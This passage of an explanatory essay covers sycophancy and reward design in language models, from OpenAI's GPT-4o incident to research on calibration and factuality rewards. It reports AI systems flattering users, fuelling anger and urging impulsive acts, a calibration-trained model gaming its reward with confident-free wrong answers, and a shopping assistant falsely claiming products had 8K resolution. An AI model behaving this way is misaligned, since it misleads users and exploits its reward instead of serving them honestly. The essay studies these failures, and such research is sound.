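OpenAI's usual tests before the launch looked good. It also had a small number of users compare the old and new versions, and their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called wrong.

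The incident concerned excessive agreement more than factual error. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's account includes no figures for factual accuracy, and encouragement to act on impulse often cannot be judged true or false. The case therefore shows that users can approve of behaviour that the developer considers bad for them, but it does not show that they preferred less accurate answers.

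Thumbs ratings may reward agreement especially strongly because they come from the person who wrote the prompt. A user who believes something false may rate an answer highly for repeating it, while an independent rater might recognise the mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. The explanation would also apply to Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions.

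In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and standing instructions. In the longer account, it also promised to change its launch process by testing for sycophancy, giving more weight to expert testers, and inviting some users to try new models early. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or hallucination, even if user comparisons looked good.

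### Rewards for correct answers and honest confidence

Developers can avoid some of these problems by rewarding correctness directly. A program can check the answer to a math problem or run a piece of code without human ratings. But a reward that counts only right answers encourages guessing. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

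Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence q with each answer and added a penalty for bad calibration:

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

Here a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states 100% confidence in a guess that has a 30% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If it states 30% confidence, the average is 0.09. In general, an answer with probability p of being right earns the highest average reward, p², when the stated confidence q equals p. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

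On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, calibration error was 0.03 with this reward and 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. Discrimination rose from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.69. On six other sets of questions, calibration error averaged 0.21 instead of 0.46, but the model still often misjudged its chances of being right on unfamiliar material.

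In a test from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small model rewarded only for calibration had a calibration error of just 0.005 but an accuracy of 0%. It could earn a perfect score by giving wrong answers and stating no confidence in them. With a reward like Damani and colleagues', it got 63% of the same questions right. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends their method by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

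Longer factual answers are harder to check. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used software that split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. They first tested existing models trained to reason, mostly on mathematics and code. The software found evidence for 38% of the claims made by one of these models, QwQ 32B, compared with 51% for a similar model without this training. An AI judge nevertheless preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time.

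Chen and colleagues then trained a small Llama model with different rewards and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the original model.

| Reward | Claims with evidence | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Supported claims | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Supported claims and detail | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Supported claims and relevance | 68.1% | 54.4% |

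Rewarding only supported claims made answers more factual, but the judge liked them less, which was partly justified because answers could drift off topic. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance solved most of this problem and reduced the share of supported claims by only 1.6 percentage points. Another AI judge set this reward by comparing each answer with one from the original model. The most successful version was therefore still trained for approval, but with a separate check of the facts.

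### What people think of the results

None of these experiments measured how making models more factual or better calibrated affected people's preference for their answers. Chen and colleagues used AI judges because checking long answers by hand is expensive, and Damani and colleagues measured only accuracy and confidence.

Reward models offer indirect evidence. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all the reward models it tested preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones. Their accuracy in choosing a correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty. Training a model on approval might therefore undo some of any earlier training to hedge honestly. The paper also describes a correction that reduced this bias, though the researchers tested it on reward models, not on people.

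Users can also object to a less flattering model. The Independent reported that after people complained GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer and added phrases such as "Good question". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The complaints were about tone, so they don't show that people wanted less accurate answers.

People may object less if developers ask for their approval later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from an AI model that played the customer. When the simulated customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero, worse than buying nothing. One assistant falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted.

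When the customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating, satisfaction and real value both rose. In an online study by Liang and colleagues, real participants were also more satisfied with assistants trained on such ratings and made better choices. A buyer soon finds out whether a television has the right resolution, but someone who asks a chatbot about history may never learn that the answer was wrong. A developer would therefore have to check the answer before asking for a rating.
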